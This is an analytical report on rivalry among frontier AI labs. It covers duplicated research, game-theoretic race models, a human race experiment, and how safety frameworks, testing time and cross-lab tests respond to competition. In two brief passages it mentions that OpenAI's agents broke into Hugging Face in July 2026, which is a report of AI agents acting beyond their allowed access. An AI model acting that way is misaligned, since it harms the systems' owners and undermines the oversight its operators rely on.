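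Secrecy also led to duplicated work in this case. A mathematician at OpenAI told Buckmaster by email that "it would be useful to avoid competing", but by then the company's agents were probably already at work. If each side had known what the other was doing, they could have divided the problems between them. Some of the overlap was still useful, because the Euler results cover different cases and each method can be used to check the other.

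### Checking the proofs

OpenAI published a written proof and a computer-checked version in Lean. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result is therefore probably right, but the computer check does not show that the written proof is correct.

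On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in which they claim to prove a singularity with no outside force, a case that OpenAI's proof does not cover. The new proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. In late November, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

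Mathematicians complain that the labs' hurry makes results harder to check. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter on 11 September that accused AI labs of putting competitive speed ahead of verification and credit. In October OpenAI claimed another major result, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. OpenAI may be right to check the proof before publishing it, but until then other experts cannot look for mistakes.

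The dispute could also make researchers less willing to share ideas with AI tools. Axios asks in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) whether scientists can safely use a lab's products for unpublished work. If scientists decide they can't, the labs will lose useful customers and some discoveries may come later.

### How much effort do labs duplicate?

AI research probably involves more hidden duplication than mathematics, since labs rarely publish experiments that fail. Nobody outside the labs knows how much. Suppose that L labs each do the same amount of research, and that a share f of each lab's experiments repeats work that all the others are doing. The share of experiments that teach something new to the group is:

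useful share = (1 − f) + f / L

If half of each lab's experiments are the same ones the other four labs run, only 60% of the five labs' combined work is useful. They would still learn more in total than a single cooperative project if competition made their combined budget more than two-thirds larger than the project's. An increase that large is plausible, given how fast spending has grown since ChatGPT.

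The formula is too harsh in counting every repeated experiment as waste, because repetition can expose errors and two labs may carry out the same idea differently. The formula also leaves out the time that labs spend rediscovering what a competitor already knows. If a crucial idea stayed secret for a year, the lost time could matter much more than the money spent on repeated experiments.

### What a real test would need

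Comparing labs or years with more and less competition while holding compute and ideas constant would hide much of rivalry's effect. If rivalry makes a lab buy more chips, and those chips lead to a better model, a researcher who holds the number of chips constant will wrongly conclude that rivalry did nothing. To test the effect properly, the researcher would have to find out why the lab bought the chips.

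Studies of other sciences can better isolate the effect of competition. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins. Projects that looked more promising attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work. The difference in quality was much smaller among groups with less need to publish first, which suggests that competition was largely responsible. AI has no obvious equivalent of those groups, because nearly every frontier lab faces the same rivals.

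Researchers could test whether rivalry speeds up AI development by studying a sudden change in competition that had nothing to do with compute or ideas. For example, a court might stop one lab from releasing models for six months without affecting its rivals' chips. Researchers could then see whether those rivals delayed training runs, moved compute from research to serving customers, or cancelled orders. They would need the labs' internal records from before and after the ruling, including the dates models finished training.

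The capabilities index could not detect an effect as small as a seven-week delay from one such event. For June 2026, Epoch's 90% range for the next leading model was eight points wide, equivalent to almost seven months of progress. Records of how each lab used its compute would give a much clearer answer, but the labs keep most of them secret from competitors.

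## What formal models and an experiment say about AI races

Economists cannot see the labs' internal records, so they have studied rivalry with formal models. They assume what labs want and how dangerous AI is, then calculate how fast each lab would choose to go. In most of these models, they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, but the calculations help show which assumptions matter.

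### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, and the team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

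score = c − s

The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1. If a rival wins without a disaster, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the second team can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. It will let the leader win if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. The highest level of safety at which the leader still wins is therefore:

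s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

More teams make a disaster more likely because the best two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is about 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Extra teams and enmity do the most harm when taking risks matters more than skill.

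Information about capabilities can also increase the danger. If the same teams had to choose without knowing any capabilities, even their own, each would set its precautions at s = 1/n. The chance of disaster would then be 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Teams that know a race is close keep reducing their precautions below their rivals', since a very small cut is enough to take the lead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

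The model also has a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 20 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If a rival wins, the firm faces the same risk of catastrophe but has no chance of the prize, so its expected value is −8. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win the race than lose it. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). According to the article, this may help explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

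Giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always makes AGI arrive sooner in this model, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. The risk falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, and rises if there are more. The model therefore implies that restricting every firm's compute could make an industry with few firms more dangerous.

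### Watching what a rival does

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real labs can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) captures some of this by modelling two firms that each choose when to stop developing AI for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop at a limited level of capability, though perhaps later than a monopolist would. If each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

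If each firm strongly suspects that its rival is reckless enough never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop instead of stopping straight away. Even faster detection makes early stopping possible again.

In their later paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to pause and restart. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing means advancing at speed g, and racing means advancing at speed 1.

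A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). But if one firm slows down while its rival races anyway, the slower firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the danger of racing, λ, expressed as a constant rate:

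| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two amounts | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, so the danger lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Future profits are discounted at a rate of 3. For each unit of current profit, two evenly matched firms can expect 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.345 by racing and only 0.340 by letting the rival catch up. The firms can therefore end up racing even though both would be better off if both paced.

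Hidden progress makes pacing harder to maintain. Suppose a firm keeps its new models secret for a time L before deploying them. A firm that breaks a tacit agreement can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. In the example, if the danger is the same at every level above safety, pacing fails when L is longer than the time in which the pacing firms' profits would grow by about 36%. Pacing can survive any delay if the danger is great enough, but fails even with immediate deployment if the danger is small enough.

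Labs have often had models for months before releasing them, so this problem is realistic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator reveal their internal progress. Information is dangerous in the 2016 model because each team makes a single decision and uses the information to choose how far to cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can use it to respond if its rival starts to race, which gives the rival a reason not to.

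Nobody has measured α, β or λ for real labs, so the model cannot show whether those labs could slow down without government help. It also assumes that both firms know how dangerous racing is and that safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. Labs that disagree about the danger could also disagree about whether pacing is in their interest.

### How much delay a racing lab will accept

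*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between several labs. The model covers the takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share, x, of its compute to use for capability research. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

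A lab that does less capability research takes longer to finish the takeoff. This gives safety researchers more time, and a year of their work cuts the later danger by about 64% in Gan's main scenario. But it also means more months with dangerous models in use. Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff as a cumulative hazard, H, which gives the probability of catastrophe:

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

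The value of a month of delay, V, is the net amount by which it reduces H. If T(x) is the length of the takeoff in months, then:

V = (extra hazard from slightly more research) / (months saved by that research)

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If the labs avoid one, each keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A lab therefore tries to maximise:

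payoff = e^(−industry hazard) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later income less valuable, and p is the lab's chance of winning the prize. The industry hazard is the average of the labs' values of H, so each of N labs contributes one Nth of it. The chance of winning depends on when the labs finish:

p = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) for all labs)

The number κ measures how much winning the prize depends on speed. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. At κ = 0 every lab is equally likely to win at any speed, and at very high values the fastest lab almost always wins.

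Now suppose that all N labs are level and one of them considers a small delay. The effects on its payoff, as a proportion of that payoff and per month of delay, are:

- The industry hazard falls by V/N, because the delay affects only one of the N labs.
- Later income costs the lab r.
- Its chance of winning falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected value, B + Π/N, gives a cost of κ(N − 1)π/N. The symbol π stands for the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).

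The lab accepts the delay only if the benefit is at least as large as the costs:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a racing lab:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule would delay all the labs together. The hazard would fall by the full V, and no lab would lose ground in the contest for the prize. The only cost would be later income, so the rule that is best for the labs as a group accepts another month whenever:

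V ≥ r

Gan's main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing lab's threshold is therefore:

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the hazard, H, by at least about 0.083. If the probability of catastrophe were 75%, a cut of that size would bring it down to about 73%. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. The racing threshold is 33 times as high, mostly because labs are competing for the prize.

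### Fewer labs, shared findings and one cautious lab

These thresholds lead to very different outcomes in Gan's main scenario:

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
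| Three labs under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule limited to 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In Gan's model, removing one of three labs has a large effect because the two that remain choose to do much less research. The threshold falls from about 8.3% to 5.0% because each lab has one fewer rival and bears half of the danger it creates instead of a third. The size of the labs' response comes from Gan's assumptions about the prize, not from observations of real labs.

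Gan also assumes that each lab has its own compute, and that the industry is no more dangerous when more labs do the same share of research. If each additional lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may each slow down as the industry grows, but total risk still rises with every lab added from one to five in the calculations. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms increase the danger, even though their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms.

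If labs published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Every lab would finish at the same time, so no lab could improve its chance of winning by doing more research. A lab that did slightly more would speed up the whole industry by 1/N of that increase and raise the industry's hazard in the same proportion. It would therefore weigh V/N against r/N, which again gives V ≥ r.

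Real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab can gain a head start by publishing its findings late, and it can keep some research private. The leading American labs have moved further from the ideal by publishing fewer of their methods. Gan's model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use the published findings.

If only one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. They finish in about 20 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If one lab instead cuts its research to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs are held to that limit.

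It is not certain that rivals would slow down at all. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that a firm's convincing commitment to safer development should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's business:

Π / B > N(N − 2)

With three labs, rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than three times B. In the main scenario it is worth exactly three times B, so rivals don't respond to a very small cut, but they do slow down after a large one. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up after a small cut.

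Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and concludes that it would not slow the race. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. More safety work could still reduce the risk. Raising the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%.

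### What the calculation assumes

The 18 months and the 75% probability are inputs to Gan's model, not findings. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chooses κ to make this the equilibrium. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be to explain that much research, but it cannot show that competition is the cause.

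A share of 50% is not obviously unreasonable, since research and internal use already take up most of Anthropic's compute budget, although some of that is safety research. But a lab might allocate its compute differently once AI had automated machine-learning engineering.

The 69 months depend on another strong assumption, that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do. Since four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research in the model, the length of the takeoff works out as approximately:

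2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% / x)

For x = 0.06%, this gives a takeoff of 69 months. By then, each lab would have roughly 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, nearly all of it serving customers. Labs might well buy fewer chips if they were using hardly any for capability research, and the takeoff would last longer. The scenario with a 12-month limit on delay is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% risk.

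The model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, even though customers receive much of the compute. Including it could slow the race, because a lab would earn more by moving chips from research to paying customers. It could also speed up the race, because customers spend most on the newest models, as Anthropic's do. The model also keeps each lab's safety effort fixed. A lab that could change it might respond to competition by cutting it, or by moving customers' compute into safety, since customers' payments don't count in the model.

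In Gan's model, racing labs go too fast because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Removing the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while a common rule lowers it to 6%. By this measure, the contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, though its importance depends on how Gan measures it.

But if each lab is first made to count all the danger from its own research, the probability falls from 75% to 33% while the labs are still competing for the prize. Removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order changes the result because the two causes reinforce each other. When a lab counts only a third of the danger, each reason to hurry has three times as much influence on its choice. Gan's average of the two measures is 65%, but there is no better reason to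 treat the average as the true share than either measure.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for either 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. If the probability is below about 12%, labs would use more than half of their compute for research even without a contest, because they want earlier income and ignore most of the danger they create. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model should be higher, but how much higher is a matter of judgement.

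### An experiment with pairs of players

In all these models, labs calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

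Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. There were at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players could see what their opponent had done and who was ahead. They also earned a little in each round:

| Choices | Player's payment | Opponent's payment |
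|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The player who had moved furthest won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

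Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. Participants received £2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to £5 from the race and a separate gambling task.

On average, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and the standardised difference between the two groups was practically zero (−0.03). Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90%. Players' willingness to take risks in the gambling task didn't predict their behaviour in the race either.

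The incentives may help explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, a player who chose Unsafe once would beat an opponent who always chose Safe, and would face only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even in the group with the highest maximum risk, 90%, that player would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 if both players always chose Safe and tied.

The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, eight percentage points more than the others. The standardised differences were fairly small (0.34 and 0.32), and both were only just statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

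Players responded to each other, and this was the clearest pattern. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. The effect was weaker under a different statistical method, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others. For players who had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by only a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

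The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when players' first choices were excluded. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead seemed, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses of opponents and race position, so a new experiment would need to confirm the results.

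The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful. Every player had a rival and the same prize for winning, so there was no group without competition to compare them with. An opponent's last choice may itself have been a response to something the player did earlier, so it cannot be treated as an independent cause.

The danger in the experiment also differed from the one in the economic models. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the catastrophe in Gan's model destroys the value of every lab. Ignoring harm to others is half of Gan's explanation for racing, and the experiment could not test it. The players were also individuals, 44% of them from South Africa, who played briefly for a few pounds, while a lab's decisions involve many people and billions of dollars. A more useful experiment would compare players with and without a rival, and make one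 player's setback hurt both.

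## Whether rivalry weakens or strengthens safety

Some of the best evidence on how competitors affect a lab's caution comes from safety frameworks, the labs' published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made parts of their rules depend on what rivals do.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "high" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "critical" capability if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before releasing a high-capability model, and during development for a model that reaches the critical level.

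The revision, described in OpenAI's blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also lets the company relax these requirements if another company develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards in the same area would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

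The argument for this clause is that one lab's safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a careless lab's model will plan a cyberattack for anyone, a refusal from ChatGPT stops few attackers. But the clause could also allow safeguards to weaken gradually across labs. A rival could halve its protections, OpenAI could cut its own by almost as much while staying slightly stricter, and a third lab could follow. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, among the critics.

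The clause describes what OpenAI may do, so it is not evidence that a rival has ever made the company weaken a safeguard. The clause may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The pledge was still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

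Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models.

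Anthropic did keep some promises about competitors. The first two below apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up research in important fields such as AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
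| Every close competitor can make such a case | To be at least as safe as they are, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. This omission mattered more by November 2026, because Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress, and OpenAI's newest model was level with Anthropic's on the capabilities index. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. That wording remains in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

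Rivalry was only one of the reasons Anthropic gave. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also blamed slow government action and tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the safeguards were more than any company could achieve alone, so a lab without competitors would have had the same difficulty. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest standard for protecting model weights from elite state hackers as "currently not possible".

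The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. In a footnote to earlier versions, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones move ahead, had not yet arisen. A company that wanted looser rules for commercial reasons could use its rivals as an excuse. Even so, both companies expect competition to make their strictest promises hard to keep, and have planned for that in writing.

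### Time for testing

Reports about safety testing are more direct evidence that rivalry can make a lab hurry. In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's developer conference that May, and that safety staff had nine days for their tests and worked up to 20 hours a day. People familiar with the matter said a later analysis put the model above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment in August rated persuasion as borderline medium, which was within the limit. OpenAI later removed persuasion from its framework, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm.

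The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months to do so, and said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers were due to have less than a week with o3. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, said it had a relatively short time to do so. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its framework shortly after reports of faster safety reviews.

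OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Its April 2025 post said they could keep up with a "faster cadence" of new models, while experts would continue to carry out slower investigations. A shorter test is not always a worse one. If a model misbehaves in a share q of trials, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n trials is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A fault that appears once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of being found in 3,000 trials and a 95% chance in 30,000. Software might run 30,000 trials in an afternoon if somebody has already written a test that recognises the fault. People take much longer to think of new ways a model could be dangerous, and computers save less of that time.

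More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or use, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It says these requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but not by how much. OpenAI strengthened its checks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that accident prompted the change more than competition did.

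Some wikis give, without a source, a percentage by which competition has shortened safety testing. These figures deserve no weight, because calculating them would require comparable records of testing from before and after competition increased, and the news reports give only a few examples from individual models.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company could do more good by competing than by staying out. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that because many developers can build AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it. A developer's choices determine how well a model resists misuse, how closely researchers can examine it and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a careful lab that stays out leaves those choices to others.

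Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one lab shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals copy it to win the same employees and customers. The term does not mean building safe AI before anyone else can build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

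Amodei's account comes from Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical response from December. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits want. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, and the rivals may have had other reasons to change.

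Business customers could have a similar effect, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions and report honestly what it has done. If the safest model is also the most dependable, a lab can earn money from safety work. Rivals may also find faults in one another's models that the developers missed or preferred not to publicise.

### How safety frameworks spread

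The dates on which the main Western labs published their first frameworks seem at first to support Amodei.

| Date | First framework |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| February 2025 | Meta, with a draft from xAI |

Anthropic says its safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI (2023) published its first version on 18 December, three months after Anthropic's, and Google took eight months. But governments were also pressing the companies to explain their safety policies, and Britain asked for them before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next one, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs just before or during the Paris summit, so the deadline probably influenced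 them more than Anthropic's example did.

The footnotes of OpenAI's 2025 framework contain better evidence of copying. OpenAI acknowledges that its separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A more recent example is the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and which OpenAI reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the change as echoing the written constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude. The resemblance does not prove that OpenAI was following Anthropic, since the Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI reason to rethink how its models behave.

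Weaker rules can spread in the same way. Anthropic's footnote about careless competitors appeared in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its safety measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. A lab that reads its rivals' frameworks for good ideas will also see their exceptions, though the three companies may have reached the same conclusion separately.

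Voluntary rules can also help bring about laws, which bind companies that would not have copied the rules themselves. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says voluntary policies helped inform these requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements. A lab that wants to drop its framework because a competitor has none must now also consider the law. However, companies that are legally required to publish a framework still have considerable freedom over what to put in it.

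### Cross-tests and independent grades

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Both relaxed some safeguards to allow the testing. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own Claude models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests that checked whether models invent facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but got more answers wrong.

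Anthropic therefore published evidence that a competitor's model was at least as safe as its own, which a company interested only in winning customers would have little reason to do. The labs also cooperated during a commercial quarrel. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said OpenAI could still use it for safety tests. The main weakness of the exercise was that the models were already on sale, so even a very bad result could not have delayed their launch.

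Felstead (2025) says in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint tests can reveal blind spots a lab would miss on its own. He lists other ways for labs to work together on safety, such as sharing reports of accidents and near misses or giving one another computing power for safety tests. But he warns that fear of competition law could discourage labs from cooperating even when it would be legal. American authorities withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and Anthropic asked the government that year to explain what the law allows.

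The Future of Life Institute, whose president criticised OpenAI's clause, asks outside experts to grade the companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies were in the D range. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades had improved slightly since July, while Anthropic's had stayed the same. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

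A race to the top should produce this narrowing among the leading companies, but the index changed some of its measures between editions. The five companies graded in the D range fit Amodei's theory less well, because they had more than two years to copy the leaders. The index depends partly on what companies disclose, so it may underrate those that do good work in private. Its grades are also a year old and predate both OpenAI's stricter rules and the loss of Anthropic's pledge.

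### Harms that customers notice

Competition probably encourages some kinds of safety more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's users from those that harm outsiders. Markets help prevent the first kind because customers can leave, but they do much less to prevent rare disasters whose victims aren't customers. Trout works for an insurance business and recommends requiring large AI developers to insure against catastrophes, but his distinction is useful whether or not insurance is the right policy.

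Even a large lab can lose only as much as it is worth, however much damage it causes. A lab that considered only money would adopt a precaution if:

extra business + (fall in chance of disaster × lab's own loss) ≥ cost

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year, attracts $0.5 billion in extra business and makes a disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. A lab worth $1.3 trillion, about as much as Anthropic, would value the lower risk at no more than $1.3 billion, because it can't lose more than its own worth. Its total benefit would be at most $1.8 billion, so it would decide against the precaution. If the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, though, the lower risk is worth $10 billion to everyone together. A start-up worth $5 billion would value it at no more than $5 million.

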